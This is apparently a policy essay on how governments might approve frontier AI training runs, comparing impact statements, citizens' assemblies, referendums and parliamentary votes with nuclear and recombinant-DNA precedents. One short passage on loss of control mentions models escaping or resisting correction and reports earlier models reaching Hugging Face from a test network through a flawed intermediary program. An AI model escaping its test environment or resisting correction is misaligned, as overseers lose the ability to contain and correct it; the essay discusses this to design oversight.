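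An environmental review of a data centre examines its electricity and water use, noise, air pollution and effects on wildlife. Its conclusions would be the same whether the chips were going to train a weather model or a frontier model. Local permits don't cover the choice of model either. In July 2025 the health department in Memphis, Tennessee, approved 15 gas turbines for xAI's data centre after a public hearing. A week later xAI released Grok 4, which it had trained there. Residents had been able to object to the turbines' exhaust, but nobody had asked them about the model.

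NEPA can't easily be applied to AI training. When a company trains a model on its own servers, there is no federal action to trigger a review. If Congress created a licence for training, granting one would be a federal action, but NEPA would still cover few of the harms people worry about. In *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), the Supreme Court held that regulators did not have to study whether restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island would harm the mental health of people living nearby. An effect has to be closely connected to a change in the physical environment, and most job losses and cyberattacks caused by AI would not be. After *Seven County*, an agency could also treat a customer's misuse of the model as a separate activity that it need not study. Congress would therefore need to pass a new statute listing the effects to study.

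### An impact statement for the example run

Such a statute might require six parts. The last column shows how much of each the developer could support with evidence before training begins.

| Part | What it would contain | Evidence available beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Expected capabilities | Predicted test scores at each checkpoint, with ranges | Moderate: smaller experiments and the previous model |
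| Misuse | How much the model might help attackers, and the safeguards | Moderate for skill, weak for the number of attackers |
| Loss of control | How the model could escape or resist correction, and what would stop it | Good for past incidents, none for the probability of a disaster |
| Work | Tasks the model could take over, and who does them now | Weak |
| Energy | Electricity, water and emissions | Strong |
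| Alternatives | Not training, training later, or training a smaller model | Strong for costs, weak for lost benefits |

Energy is the easiest part of the review. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling, the example run draws 150 megawatts and uses 360 gigawatt-hours over 100 days, about as much as 34,000 American homes use in a year. An auditor could check the total against the electricity bill. Belfield projects that the largest run of 2030 could need a data centre drawing five gigawatts.

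To address misuse, the developer could report trial results from its previous model. For example, a trial might have found that 25% of novices who used that model completed a difficult laboratory procedure, compared with 10% of those who used only a search engine. In the impact statement, the developer could then give a range for the new model and explain the reasoning. The developer could not say how many people would try to make a weapon, which affects the danger just as much.

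For loss of control, the statement should describe every incident with earlier models and the exact connections between the test network and the outside world. OpenAI, for instance, would have had to disclose the intermediary program through which its models later reached Hugging Face. Reviewers could not have known about the program's flaw, but they could have asked why the test network needed any connection at all. For the chance of catastrophe, a range of estimates from several named experts, with their reasons, would be more useful and honest than a single figure, because there is no record of past disasters on which to base one.

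The section on employment would probably be the least reliable. Several developers release competing models every year, so nobody could trace a particular job loss to one run. An annual government study of all frontier models would serve readers better than a guess in each application.

Since 2023, NEPA has required agencies to describe the environmental harm of doing nothing as well as the harm of going ahead. By analogy, a statement on the example run would have to estimate what people would lose without the model, such as faster drug research, and whether a rival would train a similar one anyway. Intermediate options may matter more. The developer could stop at 3×10^26 operations, wait six months for better security, or do more reinforcement learning on a model it already has. If the statement showed that one of these options gave most of the benefit with much less risk, a board could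 make it a condition of approval.

### What algorithmic impact assessments have achieved

In 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, drew on environmental review to design algorithmic impact assessments for government agencies that use automated decision systems. The public could comment on each assessment and challenge a poor one. Belfield's proposal is closer to frontier training. In its first phase, developers would assess the risks before each run, but they would send the results to the government.

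Since 2020, Canada has required federal departments to complete an algorithmic assessment when they automate administrative decisions. The assessment is a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels of impact, and departments must publish their answers. Systems at the higher levels also need outside review and a person to make the final decision. The scheme has revealed systems that few people would otherwise have heard of. However, departments score their own systems, and residents have no right to comment on a draft. By the mid-2020s departments had published only a few dozen assessments, partly because the rule does not cover older systems and many other uses of AI.

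New York City has had worse results with a related rule. Since July 2023, employers there that use certain hiring software have had to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a study published in 2024 and found only 18 audit reports. Some of the others may have complied, because the law lets employers decide for themselves whether their software is covered. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer that published no audit broke the law. A compute threshold would avoid most of that problem.

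Courts can give an assessment more weight. In 2020 the English Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully, in part because its data protection assessment was inadequate. The police rewrote their policies and later resumed using the technology. As with NEPA, the ruling improved the paperwork and safeguards without ending the project.

### Paper compliance and delay

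Critics of impact review say that agencies write long documents to satisfy judges and then do what they had already planned. This happened almost as soon as the law took effect, at the Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed reactors. The commission did not require its hearing boards to read the environmental reports filed with an application unless someone objected. In 1971, in a case about the reactors at Calvert Cliffs, a federal appeals court ruled that it was not enough for the data to "accompany" an application (LSU Law's *Major NEPA Cases*). The court also ruled that the commission could not rely on other agencies' certificates in place of its own judgement. An AI regulator that simply accepted the report of a developer's auditor would repeat that mistake.

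Even sincere forecasts may be poor. In the 1980s the political scientist Paul Culhane checked 239 predictions from 29 impact statements against what had happened. Most were too vague to test properly, and fewer than a third were clearly close, though few were plainly wrong. Forecasts about training runs could be better because they could be checked within weeks. If the example run's statement predicts a score of 30 to 45% on a cyberattack test on day 40, everyone can know that day whether the prediction was right.

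The other main complaint is delay. A House Natural Resources Committee (2024) memo, written by the Republican majority, says that lawsuits over impact statements take 4.2 years on average. That number appears to come from a Breakthrough Institute study of cases that reached the appeals courts, which leaves out shorter disputes. Agencies won about 80% of the cases in the study, so many of the delays did not lead to a different decision. The Center for Progressive Reform replies that environmental review is rarely the main reason a project is late. Lack of money, local opposition and design changes often matter more. This argument is less reassuring for a training run, because a developer with money and chips ready has few other reasons to wait.

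Hurrying the review can also backfire. The R Street Institute (2021) found that agencies that prepared their documents quickly, such as the Forest Service, were more likely to be sued. This is only a correlation, and logging in national forests would attract opponents however long the review took.

Defenders of review reply that its largest effect comes before anyone files anything. A company that knows it must publish a weakness has a reason to fix it first. Many projects also avoid a full impact statement because their sponsors agree to reduce the damage until it is no longer significant. This effect is hard to measure because abandoned plans leave few records, but there is some evidence for it. Serge Taylor, in *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), found that environmental specialists inside the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers could get projects changed early, partly because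 outsiders might sue. Review has also changed decisions later in the process. In 1992 the energy secretary, James Watkins, told Congress that NEPA had kept his department from rushing into the wrong technology for making tritium, a material used in nuclear weapons.

Taylor's finding means that addressing one of the two complaints would worsen the other. Fewer lawsuits would reduce delay but also give less influence to the specialists inside a company who want to change the plan. Lawsuits are probably worth keeping if judges must rule quickly and only before training starts.

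Agencies already shorten the review itself by writing one programmatic statement for a whole class of projects and a brief supplement for each. An AI regulator could publish a yearly statement on all runs between 10^26 and 10^27 operations, covering general questions such as effects on jobs and likely methods of misuse. The developer of the example run would add perhaps 20 pages on its own forecasts, security and alternatives, and the public would have 30 days to comment. Each year the regulator would oversee one long study and about 36 short ones, one for each American decision.

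## Decision by a citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents chosen by lot who hear evidence, deliberate and vote. Governments and other organisations have held more than 1,000 of them, according to *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026). The lottery prevents a minister from filling the assembly with retired executives, which is a risk with lay seats on a licensing board. Most assemblies have advised on broad policy. Two precedents are closer to a ruling on a training run. One lay group judged a particular kind of laboratory work, and another judged a plan for a nuclear waste facility.

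### How an assembly works

Organisers usually select members in two stages. They first post invitations to random addresses, which also reaches tenants and people missing from the electoral roll, according to newDemocracy Foundation's *What is a Citizens' Jury?* They then randomly draw members from those who say they are available, matching the group to the population.

The AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, used this method for an assembly on AI in November 2025. According to the center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), it wrote to 7,000 people in French-speaking Switzerland, of whom 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 were free and willing to attend for four days. It then drew 40 of the 177, adjusting each volunteer's chance of selection to bring the group closer to the population in age, sex, education and political leaning. University graduates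 made up 49% of the volunteers and 37.5% of the final group.

Balancing corrects only for the traits organisers choose to balance. About one in 40 of the people invited had volunteered, and they may have been unusually excited or worried about AI. The questionnaire asked about attitudes to AI, but the center does not list those attitudes among its criteria for the draw. Climate Assembly UK, which parliamentary committees commissioned in 2019, balanced its members by how concerned they were about climate change. An assembly on a training run should likewise balance its members by how concerned they are about AI.

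A larger assembly is also more likely to reflect what the public would decide. If 55% of adults would approve the example run after studying it, and members voted independently, a random group of 41 would have a majority against the run about 26% of the time, compared with 11% for a group of 151 and 3% for a group of 329. If 65% of adults would approve, a group of 41 would have a majority against it only about 2% of the time. Members who discuss a case influence each other, so the real chance of an unrepresentative result is probably higher.

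Six days on the example run might look like this:

| Day | What the members do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Learn how training works and write their own questions |
| 2 | Question the developer about its forecasts, security and test network |
| 3 | Question critics and independent testers, including witnesses the members have picked |
| 4 | Compare views in small groups that change every hour, then list the best arguments on each side |
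| 5 | Draft possible conditions and ask the regulator whether it could enforce them |
| 6 | Vote by secret ballot and write down their reasons |

The members should settle the conditions before they vote on the run itself. Suppose 40 of 100 members would approve the run as it stands, 30 would approve it only with outside testing at every checkpoint, and 30 would refuse it. The run would lose by 60 votes to 40 without the testing condition and win by 70 to 30 with it.

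### Advisory or binding

An assembly's decision is advisory unless a law gives it effect. To make it binding, a legislature could forbid the regulator from authorizing any run the assembly rejects. A weaker law might require ministers to respond to the assembly within 30 days and give reasons for rejecting its advice, or it might let parliament overrule the assembly only by a recorded vote. A politician's promise to follow the result has no legal force, although a politician who breaks it may lose votes.

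The US Appointments Clause applies less clearly to a binding assembly than to a permanent board. A group that disbands after one case may fall outside the clause, as trial jurors do, but the courts have not settled whether people drawn by lot could grant or refuse a federal licence. A law that let the Commerce Secretary reverse the assembly's decision, with published reasons, would have a better chance in court but would give the assembly less power.

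### The Cambridge board, 1976–77

In 1976 Harvard planned to convert part of its biology building into a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join DNA from different organisms. Federal guidelines defined four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and this laboratory would be P3. Some of Harvard's own biologists objected that an altered microbe might escape. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, who had quarrelled with Harvard for years, called public hearings. In July the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also asked for a review board.

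The city manager, James Sullivan, picked the board himself rather than by lot. He explained in a letter to the council, reproduced in City of Cambridge (1976), that he decided against a panel of scientists because scientists were already divided and few lacked a settled view. He also rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral residents because he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutral residents. His choices included a nun who served as secretary to a hospital's board, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a specialist in infectious diseases, and Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor (Cramer, *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*).

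Sullivan asked the board whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. Members could request laboratory plans and safety reports from Harvard and MIT, and could hire consultants if Sullivan agreed. They had two months but took about four, meeting twice a week (Cambridge Day, 2026). They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours (The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*). In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Scheffler (2025) describes the board as a kind of citizens' court that wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt".

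Nobody could meet that standard literally, and the board did not insist on it. It decided unanimously that P3 research could proceed under the federal guidelines with extra conditions. The most important was that P3 experiments use weakened bacteria that rarely survive outside a laboratory. Institutions also had to train their staff, monitor workers for escaped organisms and put a community representative on their safety committees. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* reports that George Wald and Matthew Meselson, leading Harvard biologists on opposite sides of the dispute, both praised the board's work. Meselson's one reservation was that the conditions were strict enough for P4 experiments.

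The board could only advise, and its conditions became binding when the council passed them nine to none on 7 February 1977. Vellucci had first proposed a complete ban, which failed (Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*). The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) set a fine of $200 a day for violations and allowed the health commissioner to close the laboratory. It also banned experiments riskier than those the board had approved and created a permanent committee to review proposals and inspect sites.

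The pause lasted about seven months and kept MIT from using a P3 laboratory it already had. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that the city still forbade work that the federal guidelines allowed. Harvard was less affected at first because its laboratory was not ready. According to Scheffler, the Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert took important gene-cloning experiments to Porton Down, a British military research site, to avoid the delay.

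In 1980 the biotechnology company Biogen chose Cambridge for its American laboratory, partly because the city had already debated recombinant DNA research and neighbouring towns had not. During the council debate, Barbara Ackermann had warned that scientists would instead work "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town. The council had accidentally repealed the ordinance in 1978, and Biogen helped the city revive and revise it. The company accepted inspections but opposed a full permit review every year, which might have closed a site on which it had spent millions. An AI developer with $720 million at stake would want the same assurance that it could keep operating, but this would conflict with the power to halt a run at a checkpoint. City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (2022) shows that rules on this research are still in force, and about 130 companies now hold permits.

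The extra conditions probably did not prevent a disaster, because laboratories working under weaker rules have not caused a known public health crisis either. The case is better evidence that lay people can master a technical dispute and find an outcome both sides accept. However, the board had a great advantage because federal scientists had already ranked experiments by danger and matched each rank to precautions, so it could start from that system and tighten it. An assembly judging the example run would have no comparable, widely accepted scale. Biogen also wanted to be close to Harvard and MIT, whereas a developer can train a model in almost any data centre.

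### The South Australian jury, 2016

Forty years later, a much larger group in South Australia considered whether the state should store other countries' high-level nuclear waste. A royal commission, a formal public inquiry, had recommended this as a business. The premier, Jay Weatherill, thought the public should have a say before the government went further. The newDemocracy Foundation, an independent Australian group that runs citizens' juries, designed the process and called the result a "gateway decision" on whether there was broad consent to continue (newDemocracy Foundation's *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Engagement* (2016)).

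A first jury of 52 people chose the parts of the commission's 318-page report that everyone should discuss. After public events across the state, a second jury of 328 people met for six days over three weekends in October and November. They had to say under what circumstances, if any, the state could take the waste.

Two-thirds of the jurors answered that South Australia should not store nuclear waste "under any circumstances", as The New Daily's *SA citizen's jury vote against storing nuclear waste* (2016) reported. The reasons in the jury's 50-page report included doubts about the economics and safety, distrust of the government and a lack of consent, particularly among Aboriginal people. The economic doubts were reasonable, since the commission's forecast of huge profits came from a single consultancy and there was no market to test it against.

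The verdict had no legal force, and Weatherill at first said that the debate was not over. But within a week the opposition leader declared the plan dead. A Greens member quoted in Indymedia linksunten's *Is South Australia's nuclear dumping plan dead?* said that Weatherill lacked the votes to get a referendum through the upper house of parliament. Weatherill abandoned the plan in 2017. The advisory jury had in effect vetoed the project, but only because the opposition sided with the jury.

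The organisers acknowledged several problems. Carson (2017), in *Learnings from South Australia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle Jury*, writes that government material promoting the project made many jurors suspect that officials had already decided. On the first day, jurors wanted to know what would be built, but speakers explained how the royal commission had worked. The proposal was for a concrete bunker the size of a stadium, several hundred metres underground. Late in the process, some jurors put red dots on their name tags to mean "no", and the organisers recorded about 30 comments from other jurors who felt intimidated.

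People outside the foundation also complained. Some jurors accused the organisers of interfering in the choice of witnesses (InDaily's *Nuclear jurors question witness selection process* (2016)). One expert witness, who had supported such juries for years, published a critical account after the verdict (InDaily's *Inside the 'chaos' and 'bias' of the citizens' jury* (2016)). World Nuclear News' *Facts alone do not convince South Australians* objected that the supposedly random jury was weighted towards people who had opted in.

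These faults make the exact count less reliable, but they probably did not reverse the result. Carson estimates that about 5% of jurors, or 16 people, had strongly held views, much as in the wider community. More than 200 jurors voted no. If the state's residents were evenly divided, a random draw would almost never produce a two-to-one majority. The government's leaflets may have mattered more than the activists, because the leaflets gave undecided jurors a reason to distrust everything else they heard.

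Size also left each member less time to speak. If all 328 people had addressed the whole room over six six-hour days, each would have had under seven minutes. Eight people shared the Cambridge board's 25 hours of deliberation, which gave them about three hours each. The South Australian jurors did much of their talking in small groups, and Carson thinks this worked well on the fourth day. With hindsight, Carson would have held seven separate juries of 40 to 50 people and then brought them together. That design would also suit a decision on a training run, because the same verdict from seven independent groups would be more convincing than a verdict from one large group.

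### The French climate convention

In 2019, after the yellow vest protests against fuel taxes, President Emmanuel Macron convened 150 people, chosen by lot, to find fair ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. He promised to submit their proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to enact them directly by regulation. The group met for seven sessions and adopted 149 proposals in June 2020.

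Macron rejected three of the convention's proposals within days, including a motorway speed limit of 110 kilometres an hour and a tax on dividends. Ministers and parliament then weakened many others. The convention had wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the law passed in 2021 set the limit at two and a half. A referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution never took place, because the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording. When the members met again in February 2021, they gave the government an average mark of 3.3 out of 10 for its response to their proposals.

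Parliament had the right to amend the proposals, and some of them still became law sooner than they might have without the convention. People were angry mainly because Macron had made a promise that a president could not keep without parliament's cooperation.

Partial adoption would be worse for a training run. In the earlier example, 70 of 100 members supported the run with outside testing at every checkpoint. If the government accepted their approval but dropped the testing, it would authorize a run that 60 of the same members opposed. A law could prevent this by making the approval lapse if anyone removes one of its conditions.

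### Assemblies on AI

No assembly appears to have ruled on a particular training run. Members of the EPFL assembly met over two weekends and wrote 20 advisory proposals, including a federal AI office, labels for human-made work and limits on how far AI systems can make decisions by themselves. They also called for long-term research funding, in which the organiser, an AI research centre, had an obvious interest. There is no sign that the centre steered members towards this, but a body with less at stake should organise any assembly that makes binding decisions.

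Belgium held a larger panel in 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union. Organisers invited 16,200 people and, from the more than 1,000 who expressed interest, drew a balanced panel of 60, a third of them aged 16 to 24 (Democracy Technologies (2024)). Over three weekends, the members discussed AI's effects on work, health, defence, democracy and other areas. One organiser said the aim was "not to replace the role of legislators". In Britain, members of a smaller People's Panel on AI grew more hopeful about the technology's uses as they learned its limits, according to the Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Let's give people power over AI*.

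All three groups were given broad questions, and members could leave out whatever they didn't agree on. To rule on the example run, an assembly would have to approve or reject it based on a technical file, perhaps with a company's lawyers in the room. Success with broad questions is only modest evidence that people could make such a ruling.

In February 2026 a coalition of campaigners marched past the London offices of several AI companies and asked the British government to "back binding Citizens' Assemblies on AI and implement their decisions" (MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026)). Pull the Plug, a new group at the march, calls for assemblies with legal force (Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*). An earlier petition asking the government to enact everything a national citizens' assembly on AI recommended closed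 with 85 signatures (Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens' Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*), but most petitions attract little notice, so public demand for the idea is hard to judge.

Under a more elaborate plan from a nonprofit called AIRA, a worldwide assembly chosen by lot would write rules for AI companies, a committee would carry them out, and an arbitration body would settle disputes. This would give people outside the United States a say. But no government has given such a body authority over a company, so the rules would bind only companies that agreed to follow them.

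These proposals mostly concern general rules. An assembly that sets limits for a regulator to apply is a different institution from one that decides whether to approve each training run.

### How much people learn and change their minds

The best measurements come from deliberative polls, in which organizers survey a random sample, bring its members together to read, question experts and talk, and then survey them again. In a 1994 British poll on crime, 301 people met for a weekend in Manchester. The share who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to reduce crime fell from 57% to 38%. Participants answered more factual questions correctly afterwards. Between 1996 and 1998, eight Texas electricity companies held similar polls about how to generate power. The share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%, and the companies used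 the results in their plans.

People's opinions can therefore shift a long way in a few days, even on technical subjects, and they can become more extreme. In 2005 Cass Sunstein and two colleagues assembled small groups in two Colorado cities, one liberal and one conservative, to discuss climate change and other political issues with people from their own city. Members mostly became more extreme and more alike, and the gap between the two cities grew. Assemblies try to avoid this by mixing people with different views and giving them balanced evidence. The risk that a like-minded group will become more extreme is another reason to balance members on their attitudes to AI.

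People can learn the facts from a briefing and still decide badly, and many public questions have no agreed right answer against which to check an assembly's verdict. Criminal trials offer a rough test, because judges hear the same evidence as jurors. In the 1950s Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American judges how they would have decided more than 3,500 jury trials. The judges agreed with the juries in about 78% of cases, and disagreement was not much more common when the evidence was difficult. Most disagreements arose because jurors were more lenient, which suggests that judges and jurors differed more in their values than in their understanding of the evidence. But few of those trials involved anything as technical as a forecast of a model's abilities.

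The Cambridge board thought its members' distance from the laboratory was an advantage because they did not share what it called the "empathy factor", a scientist's concern for colleagues who might lose money or leave. This independence is useful for judging whether an activity is safe. But it could lead to a poor decision on a training run if assembly members also ignored real losses, such as slower medical research.

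### Framing, briefings, accountability and cost

Whoever writes the question can influence the answer. "On what conditions should the company train this model?" implies that training will happen, and "Should we allow this dangerous run?" encourages members to refuse. Even a neutral question about one run prevents members from choosing a different policy for all runs. Organisers could copy South Australia's first jury and let a separate group chosen by lot settle the wording and decide what the briefing must cover. Members should also be free to report that they were asked the wrong question.

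The assembly's dependence on briefings is harder to fix. The developer knows more about the example run than anyone else, and its experts will have practised their answers. In Cambridge, the scientists who wanted the research to proceed had the more polished case. An assembly would need its own technical staff, funding for opponents of the run and the power to call witnesses. Some members might also need security clearance to see the most sensitive evidence. These measures would reduce the developer's advantage but not remove it. Legislators and judges face the same problem, often with less time for each case than the Cambridge board had, so the objection applies to almost any system in which someone other than the developer decides.

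Voters cannot remove an assembly's members, who go home after the vote. Democracy Technologies describes a growing backlash from critics who say that assemblies take power from elected representatives, an argument that contributed to the British Labour Party's decision to drop plans for them. Defenders usually reply that assemblies only advise, but that does not apply to an assembly whose decisions are binding. A better answer is that an elected legislature would create the assembly and could abolish it, and that members without political careers have no donors to please.

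Assembly members could still be bribed or threatened. If 100 members were about to refuse the example run by 55 votes to 45, changing six votes would reverse the result. Paying those six members $1 million each would add less than 1% to the cost of the run. The law would therefore need to treat members like jurors, with secret ballots, protected identities and prison terms for anyone who tampers with the vote. Members would also have to disclose any shares they hold in AI companies, but excluding everyone whose pension fund holds such shares would disqualify much of the public.

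Money is a weaker objection. The French convention cost more than €5 million. An assembly costing $6 million would add about 0.8% to the price of the example run, and 36 of them a year would cost $216 million. The developer could pay a fee to the regulator, which would hire the organisers. Time is a tighter constraint than money, because Carson recommends six meeting days about three weeks apart. An assembly would therefore take around 15 weeks, slightly longer than the example run.

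### A standing panel on call

Some of that time is spent recruiting people and teaching them the basics. A standing panel would allow both to happen in advance. Suppose 600 people chosen by lot served for a year and spent four days learning how training works. For each application, a second lottery would pick 50 of them to sit for four days. Thirty-six decisions would require 1,800 seats, so each person would hear three cases and serve for 16 days in all. Their replacements could join in stages so that every case had some experienced members.

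The German-speaking region of Belgium has had a permanent citizens' assembly system since 2019. A council of 24 residents chooses topics and follows up on the results, and separate assemblies of up to 50 people, chosen by lot, study each topic. The assemblies only advise, but the regional parliament must discuss their recommendations and explain any refusal. Because the system is permanent, the region doesn't have to build a new organisation for each assembly.

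American federal grand juries are closer to a panel on call. They have 16 to 23 members, drawn from the public, who usually serve for up to 18 months and decide in secret whether prosecutors may bring serious charges. At least 12 must agree. Their record also suggests a risk in hearing only one side, because the prosecutor presents the case and the defence has no right to take part. In 2010 federal prosecutors pursued about 162,000 cases and recorded only 11 in which a grand jury had refused to indict. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because many of the 162,000 cases never needed a grand jury and prosecutors tend to bring cases they expect to win. Even so, a standing panel could become just as compliant if it heard only from developers and a regulator it met every month.

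Longer service creates other risks. Developers would have a year to identify the 600 members and win them over, and members who handled several cases might start to think like the industry's staff. Choosing the 50 only days before a hearing would make lobbying less efficient, and a one-year limit would stop membership from becoming a career. In the United States, a year-long post with power over licences would also look more like a federal office than a seat on a single assembly would, so Congress might have to let a Senate-confirmed official review the panel's decisions.

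## Decision by referendum or by parliament

A referendum lets all voters decide, rather than a sample of them, while a parliamentary vote leaves the decision to politicians whom voters can later remove. Both kinds of vote have decided the future of individual nuclear plants, and those cases are the closest precedents for a national vote on a training run.

A vote can concern one project or a rule that covers many, and the result can be binding or advisory. Four European votes on nuclear power cover all the combinations.

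| | Binding | Advisory |
|---|---|---|
| One project | Austria, 1978: may the finished plant at Zwentendorf start? | Canton of Bern, 2011: should a new reactor replace the one at Mühleberg? |
| A general rule | Switzerland, 1990: a ten-year ban on new plants | Sweden, 1980: how to phase out nuclear power |

Voters could likewise decide whether a developer may carry out the example run, or whether to ban every run above 10^27 operations until 2030. The ban would need only one referendum, but someone else would have to judge the runs below the limit.

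### How a vote is called

Switzerland votes on national questions more often than any other country. Amendments to its constitution go to a vote automatically. Opponents of an ordinary law can force a vote by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days of its publication. Voters can also propose a constitutional amendment by collecting 100,000 signatures within 18 months. These requirements equal 0.9% and 1.8% of the country's roughly 5.6 million voters. In the United States, 0.9% of voters would be about 2.2 million people.

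In a Swiss vote on a law, the question is whether voters accept it. When citizens propose an amendment, the Federal Chancellery checks the title before they start collecting signatures and can change it if it is misleading. Parliament can't rewrite a valid proposal, but it can put an alternative on the same ballot. The options offered also matter. In Sweden's 1980 referendum on nuclear power, all three plans on the ballot would eventually end its use, so people who wanted to keep it had nothing to vote for.

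Switzerland has no minimum turnout, or quorum, for referendums. In Italy, a vote to repeal a law counts only if half the electorate takes part, which gives opponents of repeal a reason to stay at home. Suppose 60 of every 100 voters would take part, 35 for repeal and 25 against. If the 25 stay at home, turnout drops to 35% and the law survives.

The Swiss government announces the questions at least four months ahead. Voters receive their ballot papers and a booklet with both sides' arguments three to four weeks before voting day.

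Swiss law has provided for a national vote on a single reactor. Under a 2003 act, a new plant needed a licence from the government and then approval from parliament, and opponents could force a national vote on that approval by collecting 50,000 signatures. Nobody has used the procedure, because the government suspended all three applications after the 2011 Fukushima accident and voters backed a ban on new plants in 2017. This procedure would suit training runs better than automatic referendums, since uncontroversial runs would go ahead without a popular vote. However, the period for collecting signatures would last as long as the example run.

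The United States has no national referendum. A binding one would probably require a constitutional amendment, because the Constitution gives federal legislative power to Congress. About half the states let citizens put laws on the ballot. California currently requires 546,651 signatures, collected within 180 days.

### Zwentendorf, 1978

Austria had finished its first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, before voters decided on it. Opposition had grown during construction, and the Socialist chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, did not want his party to take the blame alone. In June 1978 parliament passed a law allowing the plant to start and put the law to a referendum. Nuclear Monitor's *The AAI-Page* (1998) calls this the world's first national and binding referendum on nuclear energy.

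Voters rejected the statute on 5 November by 1,606,308 votes (50.47%) to 1,576,839 (49.53%), according to Zwentendorf's *The year 1978*. If 14,735 of those who voted against the statute had voted for it instead, the plant would have opened.

Some of those people may have been voting about Kreisky. According to the museum Haus der Geschichte Österreich, the conservative People's Party turned against nuclear power "overnight" once he had called the referendum. Kreisky then hinted that he might resign if he lost, and the party's members campaigned harder. His opponents now had a reason to reject a plant they might otherwise have accepted. A few Socialist politicians and the tabloid *Kronen Zeitung* also opposed the plant, but the margin was so small that the hint could have decided the result. A president who staked a career on the example run would likewise invite people to vote on the president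 rather than the run.

Kreisky stayed in office and won an absolute majority six months later. In December 1978, within six weeks of the vote on a single plant, parliament banned nuclear power altogether. Supporters collected more than 400,000 signatures in 1980 to reopen the question, but failed. The owners gave up in 1985, by which time the plant had cost 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion (Zwentendorf's *After the referendum*).

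### Rancho Seco, 1988–89

The Rancho Seco reactor near Sacramento belonged to a public utility with an elected board. It broke down repeatedly and stood idle for more than two years after an accident in December 1985. In June 1988 voters considered one measure to close the plant at once (Measure B) and another to give it an 18-month trial followed by another vote (Measure C). The Los Angeles Times article *Voters Favoring Slow Growth, N-Plant* reported that early returns were narrowly against closure and in favour of the trial.

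Opponents of the plant had asked a judge to label Measure C "advisory only". The judge ruled that a yes vote would bind the utility, but doubted whether it would still apply if the utility sold the plant (Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Vote Held Binding*). A law on training runs would need to make the result binding on any new owner, or a developer that lost a vote could transfer its plans and chips to another company.

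In the second vote, a year later, 53.4% rejected a measure to keep the plant running, on a turnout of about 40%, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *SACRAMENTO VOTERS SHUT DOWN NUCLEAR PLANT*. The votes to close it therefore came from about 21% of registered voters. The result was not legally binding, but most board members had promised to respect it, and the operators prepared to begin the shutdown the next day. In September the board turned down a consortium's $250 million offer to buy and run the plant.

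Sacramento's vote was unusual, since fifteen earlier American referendums on nuclear power had the opposite result (*Ranch Seco*, 1989). The reactor's opponents had concentrated on its cost because they doubted that safety arguments would win a majority. Residents could judge the cost from their own bills and from years of breakdowns. Voters asked to approve the example run before it began would have no such record.

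### Parliament and the host municipality in Finland

Finland's parliament has voted on nuclear plants one at a time. Under a 1987 act, a company that wanted to build one applied for a "decision-in-principle". The council of the host municipality had to support the plan, and its refusal was final. The nuclear safety authority looked for any obvious reason why the plant could not be safe. The government then decided whether the plant served the overall good of society. If the government approved it, parliament could uphold or reverse the approval but not amend it. The act also barred applicants from making commitments large enough to limit parliament's freedom to refuse.

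Parliament used that freedom to reject a fifth reactor in September 1993, by 107 votes to 90, and to approve one in May 2002, by 107 to 92. Between the votes there had been two elections and a new international target for cutting emissions. Most parties split, so members were judging the reactor more than the government. The Greens left the governing coalition over the approval.

This system will end on 1 January 2027 under a new Nuclear Energy Act, which parliament passed on 17 June 2026 by 126 votes to 61 (Eduskunta, *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle ydinenergialaiksi ja siihen liittyviksi laeiksi*, 2026). The government will then make the decision-in-principle, or a ministry will if the plant produces no more than 50 megawatts of heat. Parliament will receive a report but no longer vote, according to a Helsinki Times article on the government's draft, *Government to decide on nuclear projects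 under new law*. The municipality will keep its veto but use it later, before the company can apply for a construction licence, because the decision-in-principle will no longer settle the site.

The government wanted to speed up projects and attract investors (World Nuclear News' *Finland looks to reform nuclear energy legislation*). The Eduskunta's economic affairs committee argued in its report on the bill that parliament would still decide when nuclear power is acceptable, by writing the law. That makes the new act something like a standing mandate. Minja Koskela of the Left Alliance replied in the debate that parliament represents all of society, so nobody should bypass it when judging society's overall good. Other opponents wanted parliament to keep deciding on large reactors and the government to decide on small ones. The 61 votes against the bill don't measure support for these views,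 because the Social Democrats who spoke objected mainly to the removal of a ban on nuclear explosives.

Estonia, which has no nuclear plants, did the opposite. Its parliament passed the country's first nuclear energy act by 63 votes to 10, after adding a requirement that it approve any proposal to build a plant (World Nuclear News, *Estonia's Parliament passes new nuclear energy law*). Finland has five reactors and hopes to license many small, similar ones. A parliament might sensibly vote on the first few projects of a new kind and delegate the rest once they become routine. It is less clear that training runs will become routine, since each is supposed to produce a model with new abilities.

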